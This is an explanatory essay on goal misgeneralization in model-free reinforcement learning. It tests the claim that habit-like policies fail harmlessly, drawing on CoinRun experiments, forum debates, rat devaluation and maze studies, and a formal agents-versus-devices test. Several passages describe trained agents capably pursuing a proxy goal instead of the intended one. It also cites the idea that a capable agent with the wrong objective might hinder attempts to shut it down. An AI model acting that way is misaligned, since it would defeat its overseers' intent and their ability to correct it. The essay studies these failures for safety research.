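# Goal misgeneralization in model-free reinforcement learning and the claim that habits fail harmlessly

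## The argument that habits fail harmlessly

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

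The CoinRun agents remained competent when their environment changed, which bears on the argument that habits fail harmlessly. They had learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of their world, and a leading textbook compares that kind of learning to forming a habit. A habit in the wrong setting seems likely to misfire, as when someone in a rented flat reaches for a light switch that is on the other wall, and such misfires are mostly a nuisance. By this reasoning, an agent trained this way should lose its competence when its world changes, and should do no great harm as a result.

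### How such an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes in an observation at each step, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number the designer has set up to mark success. In CoinRun, the agent earns 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and here it is a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a probability for each available action. Training changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that actions that led to reward become more probable.

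The coin comes at the very end of a level, though, and the reward does not show which of the many moves before it helped. The usual remedy is to learn a value estimate as well: a guess at how much reward is still to come from a given situation. In an actor-critic system, the kind that Langosco and colleagues used, the actor chooses the actions and the critic produces the value estimates. What counts for a move is then how play went compared with the critic's estimate. This quantity is the advantage, and one form of it that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give for a stretch of play from step $t$ to step $T$ is

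$$\text{advantage at } t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k \;+\; \gamma^{T-t}\, V(s_T) \;-\; V(s_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate for situation $s$, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later reward count for less. In words: the reward that came in, plus the estimate at the end of the stretch, minus the estimate at the start. Suppose the critic's estimate is 6 at the edge of a pit and 7 on the far side, with no reward in between. The jump then has an advantage of about 1, and training makes jumping at such edges more probable.

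The CoinRun experiments train the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works in rounds. In each round, several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps under the current policy, and the program computes an advantage for every action they took. It then passes over this batch several times, each time changing the weights slightly to raise a score. Because the batch is good evidence only about policies close to the one that produced it, PPO limits how much the score can gain from changing the policy. It takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and scores the action as $\min(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A})$, where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. If the old policy jumped with probability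 0.5 and the jump had a positive advantage, raising the probability to 0.6 improves the score, but raising it further gains nothing in that round. If the advantage was negative, lowering the probability below 0.4 gains nothing further. The limit does not apply to changes that lower the score. Meanwhile the critic learns by reducing the squared error of its estimates, and then the new policy becomes the old one and the next round starts. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average was 0.82 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit or penalty.

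PPO is a model-free method, which means it learns only from rewards the agent has actually received. Its critic estimates future reward, but nothing in this loop predicts what the world will look like after an action. A model-based method also uses an explicit model of what actions lead to, so it can try out moves in simulation. A model-free update therefore cannot directly reinforce an action the agent has never tried, as Sourbut notes in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, a forum page that collects his remarks. Such an action becomes more or less probable only as a side effect of other updates, because the same weights govern many situations. What an agent does in an altered level depends heavily on that side effect.

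"Model-free" describes the training method and doesn't specify what the trained network computes. The network might learn something like a model or a plan that nobody designed.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it now meets. Moving the coin is one example. In every training level, reaching the right-hand end also meant reaching the coin, so the right-hand end was a proxy for the intended objective, which is what the reward was meant to make the agent pursue. After the shift, the agent could reach the right-hand end without reaching the coin.

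### The premises

The argument for expecting harmless failure distinguishes two ways an agent can earn little reward after a distribution shift. In incoherent failure, the agent's skills stop working, so the character runs into a wall or falls in the pit. In competent failure, the skills still work but serve a proxy goal.

1. A policy that comes from model-free training is a habit.
2. A habit taken out of its usual conditions fails incoherently.
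3. Incoherent failure does little harm.

So a policy that comes from model-free training does little harm when it fails outside its usual conditions.

This argument is reconstructed from a textbook, some research notes and a few forum threads, which were written mostly for other purposes.

The conclusion follows from the premises if each term keeps the same meaning throughout, and "habit" is the term most likely to shift. If it means only "whatever model-free training produces", these policies are habits by definition, but the psychology of habit then gives no reason to think they fail incoherently. Psychologists use the word for a response that a situation triggers and that does not adjust when its outcome loses value. There is a body of evidence on how habits in this sense fail, but to apply it, someone has to show that the networks' policies are habits of this kind.

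The claim that habits usually fail incoherently is much easier to believe than the claim that they always do, but it leaves room for exceptions, and the exceptions might be where the harm is. "Little harm" is also ambiguous, since it could mean little in absolute terms or only less than competent failure causes. Writers who come closest to the third premise mostly support the comparative version.

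### Model-free learning as habit

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* compares model-free learning to habit in its chapter on psychology. Adam Shimi's short forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes the passage, which describes habits as "behavior patterns triggered by appropriate stimuli and then performed more-or-less automatically". Goal-directed behaviour depends instead on knowing what the goals are worth and how actions bring them about. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a rat in a maze that holds several rewards. The rat can learn from experience how good each turn is, which is the habitual, model-free way, or it can learn the layout of the maze and work out the turns from that. A rat that has learned the layout has an advantage when the maze changes because it can change its behaviour quickly.

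Shimi wanted to know whether this matched a notion of goal-directedness that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had been developing. Shah compared two noughts-and-crosses players, one that searches through possible continuations for the best move and one that looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically, yet the searching player seems more driven by a goal. As a test of goal-directedness, Shah suggested asking whether one can predict what an agent does in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. Shimi thought the two players looked very much like model-based and model-free learning.

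But Shimi thought "habit" was a forced label for two of Shah's other examples of agents without goals, a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". A habit is still adaptive, only more slowly and by other means, whereas twitching never suited any environment. A habit in Shimi's sense therefore contains real competence, fitted to the conditions that formed it, and anyone who accepts the premise about incoherent failure has to explain why that competence should not survive a change in those conditions.

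Shah disputed the division in the comments. He agreed that model-based learning is typically goal-directed, since it typically searches a world model for actions that earn high reward. But powerful model-free agents usually look goal-directed too, he wrote, naming OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and the board-game program AlphaZero without its tree search. He saw a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed thinking. His simplest example was an agent with a hard-coded rule to keep its right hand on the wall. The agent will get through any maze whose walls connect and seems at least somewhat goal-directed, yet it is hard to find a model in it. Shimi answered that if an agent had *learned* the rule, he would assume it had inferred the rule from a learned model of what mazes are.

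Another participant in the same thread thought this conflated whether something is an agent with which concepts its programmers used to build it. Whether it is an agent depends on how well it can be described as one. So one can know for certain that a training method is model-free and still not know whether what it produced is best described as a habit.

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained are about as favourable a case for the habit view as deep learning offers. Their networks are feedforward, so information passes through once from screen to action and nothing carries over to the next step. The CoinRun agents therefore lack recurrence (connections that do carry information over), which a participant in a different thread, under *Inner Alignment*, guessed might be enough for search or planning to emerge inside a network.

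### Why a habit might fail incoherently

That thread also contains the best statement of why a habit should fail incoherently. Rafael Harth's *Inner Alignment*, an explainer for newcomers, uses two imaginary systems. One sorts pictures into cats and not-cats. The only cats it has seen are white, and it has learned to look for something white with four legs. The other solves mazes. Red doors marked the shortest route in all its training mazes, and it has learned to search for the next red door, then the next. A reader asked how the two were fundamentally different, since each had learned the wrong lesson from a lopsided training set. Harth answered that the maze system runs a search while the classifier applies a bunch of rules. When the reader asked what that difference amounted to, Harth said he didn't know a simple way to capture it and suggested treating it as a spectrum of competence.

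A further comment, probably by Sourbut, who replied to Harth's post elsewhere in the thread, compares a system that plans with one that behaves much the same in training but does not plan. The commenter argues that the second must rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that it picked up in training. These will "sometimes be lucky" and rest on ideas that hold somewhat beyond the training conditions, but they are less likely to fit the further the system moves from those conditions. A planning system can refine or replace its heuristics when its inputs change. The commenter was considering an adversary that people might need to disable, and concluded that they should be more optimistic about stopping one that runs on heuristics than one that plans.

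This argument gives the second premise real support, but it is narrower than the premise. It contrasts heuristics with planning, so it applies to model-free agents only if their policies consist entirely of heuristics. It also implies only that heuristics eventually fail as an agent gets further from its training, so they may keep working for a while first. We don't know how far moving the coin takes an agent from its training, though it seems fair to guess that it isn't very far.

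There is also some experimental evidence that the crudest habits, memorised sequences of actions, fail incoherently. Langosco and colleagues note, citing the work that introduced the family of games they used, that agents tend to memorise simple action sequences when training levels are too similar, and that these sequences are not robust when the environment changes.

### Why incoherent failure might be harmless

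The third premise has the longest history in AI safety, though mostly in a weaker version. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, divided the failures of machine-learning systems into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it can't handle a new situation. In a malign failure, it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano saw malign failures as a threat to humanity's survival regardless of what else is happening in the world.

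By "benign", Christiano meant that these errors do not lean systematically against what people value, not that they are harmless. He compared them to security holes, which an attacker may exploit, and said that when the stakes are high enough they could be an existential risk, just as human incompetence could. He also thought the line between benign and malign failures could blur. If a system predicts someone's preferences slightly wrongly and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction, the small error leads it to work hard toward the wrong outcome.

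Vladimir Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed splitting robustness, usually treated as a single quantity for how well a system keeps working in new conditions, into two axes. One is whether the system's capabilities carry over, and the other is whether its objective does. He identified the two resulting failures with Christiano's benign and malign failures. On this view, more robustness is not always better. If the objective has not carried over, one might prefer that the system get totally confused, because a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik was writing about systems that themselves run an optimisation process, and he conceded that nobody yet had an obvious way to measure either axis.

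A commenter under Mikulik's note added that capability failures might go away as systems grow, while failures of objective might get worse. The same discussion includes the point that robots that plan by search often do badly in new settings, because finding a good plan there is too hard for their search algorithm. So agents that plan can fail incoherently too, not only agents that act from habit.

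Langosco and colleagues put the comparison more bluntly than Mikulik. They write that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas the only risks from a failure of capability are "accidents due to incompetence". How reassuring this is depends on what the agent is operating, because incompetence is harmless in a video game but may not be elsewhere.

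Under Harth's post, Guodong Zhang asked what would happen if the maze network "just learns a mapping" and does no search. A reply said that inner alignment, the problem the post was about, would then not arise, partly because a system that runs no optimisation process probably cannot do large-scale harm, however misaligned it is. This argument does not rely on the premise that habits fail incoherently. On this view, a habit is safe because it does not search, even if it fails competently.

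### Which evidence bears on which premise

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether a behavior is a habit. An experimenter makes a reward worthless away from the task, then checks whether the animal still works for it. Testing networks in a similar way, or examining what they compute, would help show whether model-free policies are habits in this sense. Studies of animals and people who act on habits in the wrong setting can help show whether habits fail incoherently.

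If an agent in the game experiments is trained with a model-free method and then fails competently, those two claims cannot both hold without exception. Either its policy was not a habit, or some habits keep working when conditions change but produce the wrong result. The agent's score in the game is not enough to determine which.

None of this tests the claim that incoherent failure does little harm. A test would need cases where something is at stake when the skills stop working, and would compare the damage with that done when the skills keep working.

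## How habits fail in animals and people

If the second premise is right and habits in general fail incoherently when conditions change, animals' habits should fail that way too. Since at least 1908, psychologists have trained rats thoroughly in mazes and then altered the mazes. Some rats ran headlong into walls, while others ran smoothly to a place where there was no food.

Such cases count for or against the premise only if the behaviours are habits. This is hard to tell, because a rat that presses a lever out of habit, prompted by the lever itself, looks just like one that presses it because it wants food.

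### Two tests for a habit

Two old theories of learning differ on what such a rat has learned. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. Edward Tolman held that the animal learns which action leads to which outcome. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out that the theories make contradictory predictions. If Tolman was right, a rat should press less once it no longer wants the food, or once pressing no longer brings it. If Thorndike was right, neither change should affect how much the rat presses until it has new experience of pressing.

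Each prediction has its own test. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the food less appealing by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever but withholds the food, because a rat that received it could learn during the test that pressing no longer earns something it wants. In contingency degradation, the food keeps its value but now comes whether or not the rat presses. A rat that keeps track of what its presses achieve will press less. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of goal-directed behaviour, reports that animals typically do this. A habit, in the laboratory sense, is a behaviour that persists through both changes.

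Adams and Dickinson (1981) carried out the classic devaluation experiments, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and also received a second food unconnected to the lever. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the other group an aversion to the free food, so the groups differed only in whether the food they avoided was linked to the lever. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less, and a later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. These rats therefore had some knowledge of what the lever was for and were not pressing out of habit.

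Adams then studied the effect of the amount of training. According to *Investigating habits*, a review of laboratory methods, rats trained only slightly beyond the point of learning the task pressed less once they found out that the food made them ill. But *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) cites Adams's work for the finding that, after extensive training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want.

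Long training doesn't always make behavior insensitive to devaluation, though. Daw and colleagues also describe rats that learned two actions for two different foods and remained sensitive after extensive training. Somewhat thinner evidence suggests that the last act before the reward, when the rat puts its head into the food tray, also remains sensitive. A clear signal can speed up the loss of sensitivity. In the experiments of *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began with the lever sliding into the box. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session of this training and insensitive by the sixth.

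A rat acting from habit can also respond correctly to different signals. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), overtrained rats learned which of two levers to press for each signal. The experimenters then gave some of them an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning. These rats still chose the correct lever for each signal and pressed it about as much as rats with no aversion. They pressed less than the others only when the pellets started to arrive again.

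This already casts some doubt on the second premise. A rat that fails the devaluation test in this way keeps its skill. It still tells the signals apart and presses the right lever, but for food it now avoids. However, the premise concerns habits in altered surroundings, and in this test only the food's value to the rat has changed.

### Stored values and planning

Daw and colleagues explain these results using ideas from reinforcement learning. They propose that the brain has two systems for choosing actions. The model-free system stores a single number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow. They call this caching. The number carries no information about what the reward is. The model-based system works out the value of an action by searching forward through its possible consequences.

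Both systems estimate the same quantity. For an action $a$ in a situation $s$, it is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. In words, an action is worth whatever the best next action is worth, averaged over the places the first one might lead. At the end of the trial there is no next action, and the value is simply that of the outcome the animal finds. The planner keeps $T$ and the values of the outcomes, and computes $Q$ when it needs it. The caching system keeps only $Q$, and adjusts it after each experience.

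At a junction in a maze, a rat has always found cheese, worth 8 to it, down the left arm and grain, worth 5, down the right. After training, its stored values are 8 for turning left and 5 for turning right. The experimenter then gives the rat cheese in its home cage and makes it ill, so that cheese becomes worth 0. If the rat chooses by stored values, it still turns left when it returns to the maze, because it made no turns in the home cage that could have changed those values. If it plans, it predicts that turning left leads to cheese, now worth 0, and turning right leads to grain, worth 5, so it turns right on its first run back.

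The stored value does adjust if the rat keeps reaching the cheese. Suppose each visit moves it a tenth of the way towards the value of what the rat found. The stored value then falls from 8 to 7.2, 6.5, 5.8, 5.2 and 4.7, and on the sixth run the rat turns right.

Planning doesn't protect against every change. If the experimenter moves the grain while the rat is away, a rat that plans still runs to the right arm and finds nothing there, because its record of the maze is out of date. A table of stored values has no entry for a junction the rat has never met. What the rat does there depends on whether it treats the new junction as one it knows, which the theory doesn't specify. So the caching account explains why a habit persists when its reward loses its value, but it doesn't imply that a habit breaks down in an unfamiliar place.

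Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain about an action's value. Early in training that is the planner, because it can use one new experience to update its estimates for the whole task, while the caching system spreads that information through its stored values slowly. Later the caching system can become the less uncertain one, because every step of forward search adds some error and looking up a stored value does not. The planner keeps its advantage for actions close to the reward, which need little search, and for tasks with two actions and two foods, where the rat has less experience of each.

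Simulations of this scheme reproduced the pattern in the rat experiments. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since Daw and colleagues already knew the pattern and were not trying to match the exact response rates. The evidence they review from brain damage seems stronger. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, learn the task fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, ignore devaluation even after only moderate training.

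### Doubts about the tests and the theory

An animal can fail the devaluation test without having a habit. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution in a single session, which is hardly enough to form a habit. An injection then made them ill. In a later test, the rats still pressed as before unless they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. It seems they had to discover that it now tasted bad.

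Balleine and colleagues had rats perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the other way round. Eight rats had an injection that made them ill straight after the sucrose session. Another eight had it six hours later, which leaves the sucrose as attractive as before. In the test the next day, the rats injected straight away performed less of the second action, the one nearer the reward, but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, some of the rats tasted the sucrose again before the test, and these rats cut back on the first action too. The first action had looked like a habit until then, but planning with an out-of-date value for the sucrose would have produced the same behaviour.

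Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food makes the planner more certain of its worth, so the planner takes over from the caching system. If so, rats with a disabled caching system should not need to taste the food for the planner to take control.

Researchers can make the same kind of mistake with people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that poor devaluation procedures lead researchers to classify goal-directed actions as habits. For example, someone who has eaten a bowl of crisps may keep pressing the key for crisps because they still want more, rather than out of habit.

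Another problem with human experiments is that practice often fails to produce a habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to make people insensitive to devaluation by training them for longer. Some tried to repeat the one earlier procedure that had seemed to work, in which people trained for one or three days to press keys for M&Ms or Fritos, then ate one of the snacks until they'd had enough. Others told participants that a reward had lost its value. The paper suggests that this instruction may itself make people think about their goals, which would hide a habit.

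Contingency degradation has fared no better. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) describes three experiments with publicly pre-registered plans. Participants practised pressing a key that made a reward more likely, and then the rule reversed so that pressing made the reward less likely. People with three days of extra practice cut back on pressing just as much as people with less.

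Rats form habits more reliably than people do, but not always. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a selective review, notes that in many devaluation studies the actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. Garr, Bushra and colleagues tested the long-standing idea that behaviour stays goal-directed only if the animal experiences a strong correlation between how fast it responds and how much reward it gets. They varied the correlation between groups of rats, and all the groups were goal-directed. A long history of rewarded practice is therefore not enough to establish that a behaviour is a habit, and a well-run devaluation test is needed.

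Even a sound devaluation test would not show that habits come from model-free learning. An animal would ignore devaluation if it had learned a cached value, which is an estimate of reward, but also if it had learned only Thorndike's direct link between situation and response. On another view, a habit is a sequence of actions that practice has fused into one. A planner can choose to start such a sequence, which the animal then completes without checking each step, so some habits would be part of planning rather than an alternative to it.

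Daw and colleagues describe the strict separation of their two systems as a simplification, and they point out that a planner can search a few steps ahead and then rely on stored values for the rest. So "habit" and "model-free" overlap, but evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Rats in a maze that changes length

In *Orientation in the White Rat*, Carr and Watson (1908) asked how a rat running a familiar maze at full speed knows when to turn. They suspected that it relies on the feel of its own movements, so that running a certain distance triggers the next turn, and that sight and smell matter little. They built a maze that they could saw into three sections and rejoin without the middle one. Removing that section shortened four alleys but kept the sequence of turns the same. Seven rats, one of them blind, first ran the full maze four times a day for a week, until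 they ran it automatically.

When Carr and Watson took out the middle section of the maze, every rat had trouble. The rats ran squarely into the ends of the shortened alleys. One female hit the first wall so hard that she staggered for another nine feet before running normally. The first run averaged 0.39 minutes, compared with a normal 0.21 for the shortened maze. After a few collisions, some rats overcorrected by turning too early and entered a dead end that they then found hard to avoid. The rats needed about sixteen runs each to adjust fully, and Carr and Watson remark that rats can often learn a maze this complex from scratch in that many.

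The theory did not explain the rats' behavior at every corner. At one corner, the six sighted rats turned cleanly in 115 of 120 runs, while the blind rat ran into the wall. Carr and Watson considered whether sight had helped the other rats there, but they were not persuaded and left the result unexplained.

This is a very clear example of incoherent failure. The rats had been running this maze fast and accurately, but they ran into walls when the length of a few alleys changed.

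Carr and Watson then kept the rats on the short maze for three weeks before putting the middle section back. If distance triggered the turns, the rats should now turn too soon. The first alley had solid wall at the old turning point, and the rats tried to turn into it, then slid along it for eight to ten inches. Three other alleys happened to have a dead end opening at exactly the old distance. The rats turned into these openings and often ran at full speed to the far end, apparently taking them for the true path. They very rarely entered any other dead end.

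The same habit made the same rats fail in two ways on a single run. They blundered into a wall when the old distance brought them to one, but when it brought them to an opening, they turned neatly and ran down the wrong alley. The trigger misfired in both places, but only the opening left room for the action it set off. The wrong alley was short, so this is competent failure on a very small scale, but a longer one would have taken the rat further from the food.

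Carr and Watson also put trained rats down in the middle of the maze. Over 84 tests, the rats explored for an average of 12.6 feet and turned 2.5 corners before they "picked up the cue" and ran on as usual. When they had to search, they nearly always recovered the route at a corner or at the starting box. So a habit in the wrong place may fail undramatically, by not starting until the animal comes across something that triggers it.

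Nobody devalued the food in these experiments, so calling the runs habits depends on how automatic they looked. The collisions support the label, because a rat watching where it was going would have collided less often.

### The usual turn and the usual road

A different kind of maze makes the misdirected case easier to see. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats in a cross-shaped maze four times a day for 14 days. The rats always started from the same place, and the food was always in the same arm. If a rat starts at the south end and the food is in the east arm, it could learn to go to the east arm, which psychologists call place learning, or to turn right, which they call response learning. Both produce the same route on every training run.

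On the eighth and sixteenth days, Packard and McGaugh started the rats from the north end of the maze, opposite their usual start. A rat that headed for the food's usual location would still reach it, while a rat that made its usual right turn would end up in the empty western arm. Control rats, injected only with salt water, went to the food's location on day 8, but by day 16 they made the usual turn and missed the food.

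The rats that turned wrongly on day 16 still knew where the food was. Packard and McGaugh injected an anaesthetic into the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, of other rats just before the test, and these rats went to the correct place even on day 16. Rats given the anaesthetic in the hippocampus instead showed no preference on day 8 and made the usual turn on day 16. Longer training had evidently added a response that overrode the rats' knowledge of the place without erasing it. This fits the lesion studies that Daw and colleagues describe, but Packard and McGaugh tested only where a rat goes, not whether it would still go there for food it disliked.

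It is unclear whether this is competent failure. The rats' skills plainly survived the change, since they kept their footing, turned cleanly and arrived in an arm. But the test required little skill, because either turn leads into an arm and a rat that merely repeats a movement meets no obstacle. If Packard and McGaugh had put a barrier across the usual path, the rats might have found a way round it to the western arm, or they might have stopped. Only finding a way round would suggest that they were heading for something rather than repeating a turn.

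People also make what psychologists call slips of action, in which a well-practised act replaces the one they intended. For example, someone who drives to the office every weekday sets out on a Saturday to visit a friend, and the first part of the route is the same. Where the routes divide, the driver takes the road to work and may not notice for several minutes. During that time the driver still successfully stops at red lights, makes room for cyclists and gets round a parked van, and these adjustments bring the car closer to the wrong place.

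This is a common anecdote, and it may not involve a habit in the strict laboratory sense, because the driver still cares where the car ends up and will turn round on noticing the mistake. The five failed attempts to create habits in people are another reason for caution, since an everyday slip may come more from inattention than from years of repetition. Still, it is a clear case of a familiar situation triggering skilled behaviour that serves the wrong end, which is very different from running into a wall.

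Unlike the rats in the shortened maze, the driver keeps adjusting to the surroundings after the habit is triggered. The rats turned after a certain distance, wherever the wall was. The familiar junction sets off driving to work, which depends at every moment on what is in the road, so the habit can carry the driver to the office despite many changes along the way. Reaching for a light switch in a strange flat is closer to the rats' case, because the movement is over before anything can correct it.

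The second premise is therefore true of only some habits. In a new situation, a habit can fail to start, break down, or skilfully produce the wrong result. Which of these happens depends on whether the situation still contains the habit's trigger and how far the triggered skill can adjust to what has changed.

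## Telling competent failure from incoherent failure

A rat that runs into a wall has failed incoherently, while a driver who steers through traffic to the wrong building has failed competently. The rats in the cross-shaped maze are harder to classify, as are some failures of trained networks, so researchers need a definition that depends on more than their impression of a video of the agent.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization, their name for competent failure, both informally and formally. Informally, it happens when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward, called its behavioural objective. "Capably" and "appears" depend largely on the observer's judgment, which the formal definition is meant to replace with a calculation.

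### Agents and devices

The calculation comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps them predict it. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't help, because it leaves the curve of the stone's path unexplained. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that picks good moves without any search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

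Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it optimises. Any system fits both descriptions to some degree, so they ask which one makes its behaviour more probable. Langosco and colleagues write the two probabilities as

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d \in \Pi} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$$

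Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the record of where the system went and what it did. In the first sum, $R$ is a possible reward function, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior weight of $R$, assigned before anyone has seen the behaviour, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce $\tau$. In the second, $d$ is a device, $\Pi$ is the set of devices, $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$ is the prior weight of $d$, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that $d$ would produce $\tau$. Each sum is a weighted average, or mixture, of these probabilities.

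Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces there. We can use the same quantities to guess the behavioural objective, since the probability of each $R$ after seeing $\tau$ is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

We still need to specify how an agent pursuing $R$ would behave. One could train a network on each candidate reward and observe its behavior, but Langosco and colleagues concede that this is intractable. For their test, they instead assume an agent that acts at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes an optimal action, and they average over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1.

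A small example shows why assuming a goal can predict an agent's path so well. Suppose any of 400 squares might be the goal, and the agent takes a path of 20 steps, each of which is the only best move towards one particular square. An agent heading for that square takes the whole path with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{20}$, which averages 1/21 over $\epsilon$. Multiplying by the 1/400 weight on that square gives 1/8,400. Guessing each move from the four directions would produce the path about once in a trillion tries. The agent mixture therefore gives the path more than a hundred million times the probability that guessing does, even though it spreads its weight over 400 possible goals.

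### Four kinds of path

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with a fixed training goal. They generated four kinds of path and computed the probability of each under both mixtures. The table gives the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means a more probable path.

| Kind of path | How it was generated | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
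|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Goal in its usual place; shortest route there from a random start | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Competent failure | Goal moved; shortest route to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incoherent failure | Goal in its usual place; random moves from a random start for 50 steps, unless the path meets the memorised route, which it then follows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
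| Robust success | Goal moved; shortest route to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

To get the last column, give agents and devices equal odds beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{A - D}}$$

where $A$ and $D$ are the figures for the agent and device mixtures. For the competent failure, $A - D$ is −15.9, which makes the path about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture. For the incoherent failure it is 3, which gives a probability of about 0.05. The published 0.0674 differs because the table's figures are rounded.

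Three of the four kinds of path therefore count as the work of an agent. Of these, only the competent failure ends at the wrong square, so the reward distinguishes it from the other two. When the goal is in its usual place, the path fits "go to this square" and "go to wherever the goal is" equally well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level like this non-distinguishing. Every policy that is optimal for the proxy on such a level is also optimal for the true goal, so training on it doesn't favor one over the other.

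The incoherent case is less clear-cut than it looks from the probability. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so neither mixture predicted the path better than guessing would. Orseau and colleagues found much the same for 100 random moves, which scored 141.64 as a device and 144.11 as an agent, compared with 138.6 for guessing. The random walker counts as a device only because the agent description fits slightly worse.

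Behaviour that follows a simple rule looks quite different. A system that ran in circles scored 18.01 as a device against 37.48 as an agent, and one that turned whenever it faced a wall scored 20.09 against 45.55. Both are orderly, yet they fall on the same side of the test as the random walker. The rats in the shortened maze, which turned after a set distance whether or not there was an opening, were more like the wall-turner than the random walker. So "incoherent" is a loose label for that side of the test, since it covers both behaviour with no pattern and behaviour with a pattern that serves no goal on the list.

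A script generated all of these paths, not a trained network, and Langosco and colleagues designed the competent failure to match what they had seen their trained maze agents do. The exercise shows that the definition sorts clear cases as intended, but it provides no evidence about how networks fail. Langosco and colleagues didn't apply the formal test to their game-playing agents. They acknowledge that sensible prior weights for goals are usually hard to choose and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For the games, they instead use the informal definition and propose a proxy that would explain what the agent does.

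### A lookup table would pass as an agent

The gridworld comparison is uneven because a device sees only the type of square it is facing (empty, wall, start or goal), whereas an agent sees its own row and column. A table could list, for each of the 400 squares, which direction to move to follow the shortest route to the old goal. A system using this table would look up its square and move, without planning. But it would take exactly the same paths as a planner heading for the old goal, so it would get the same scores of 14.1 and 30, and the test would classify it as an agent.

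Such a table is about as pure as a habit can be. If the old goal lost its value, the listed directions would stay the same, just as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

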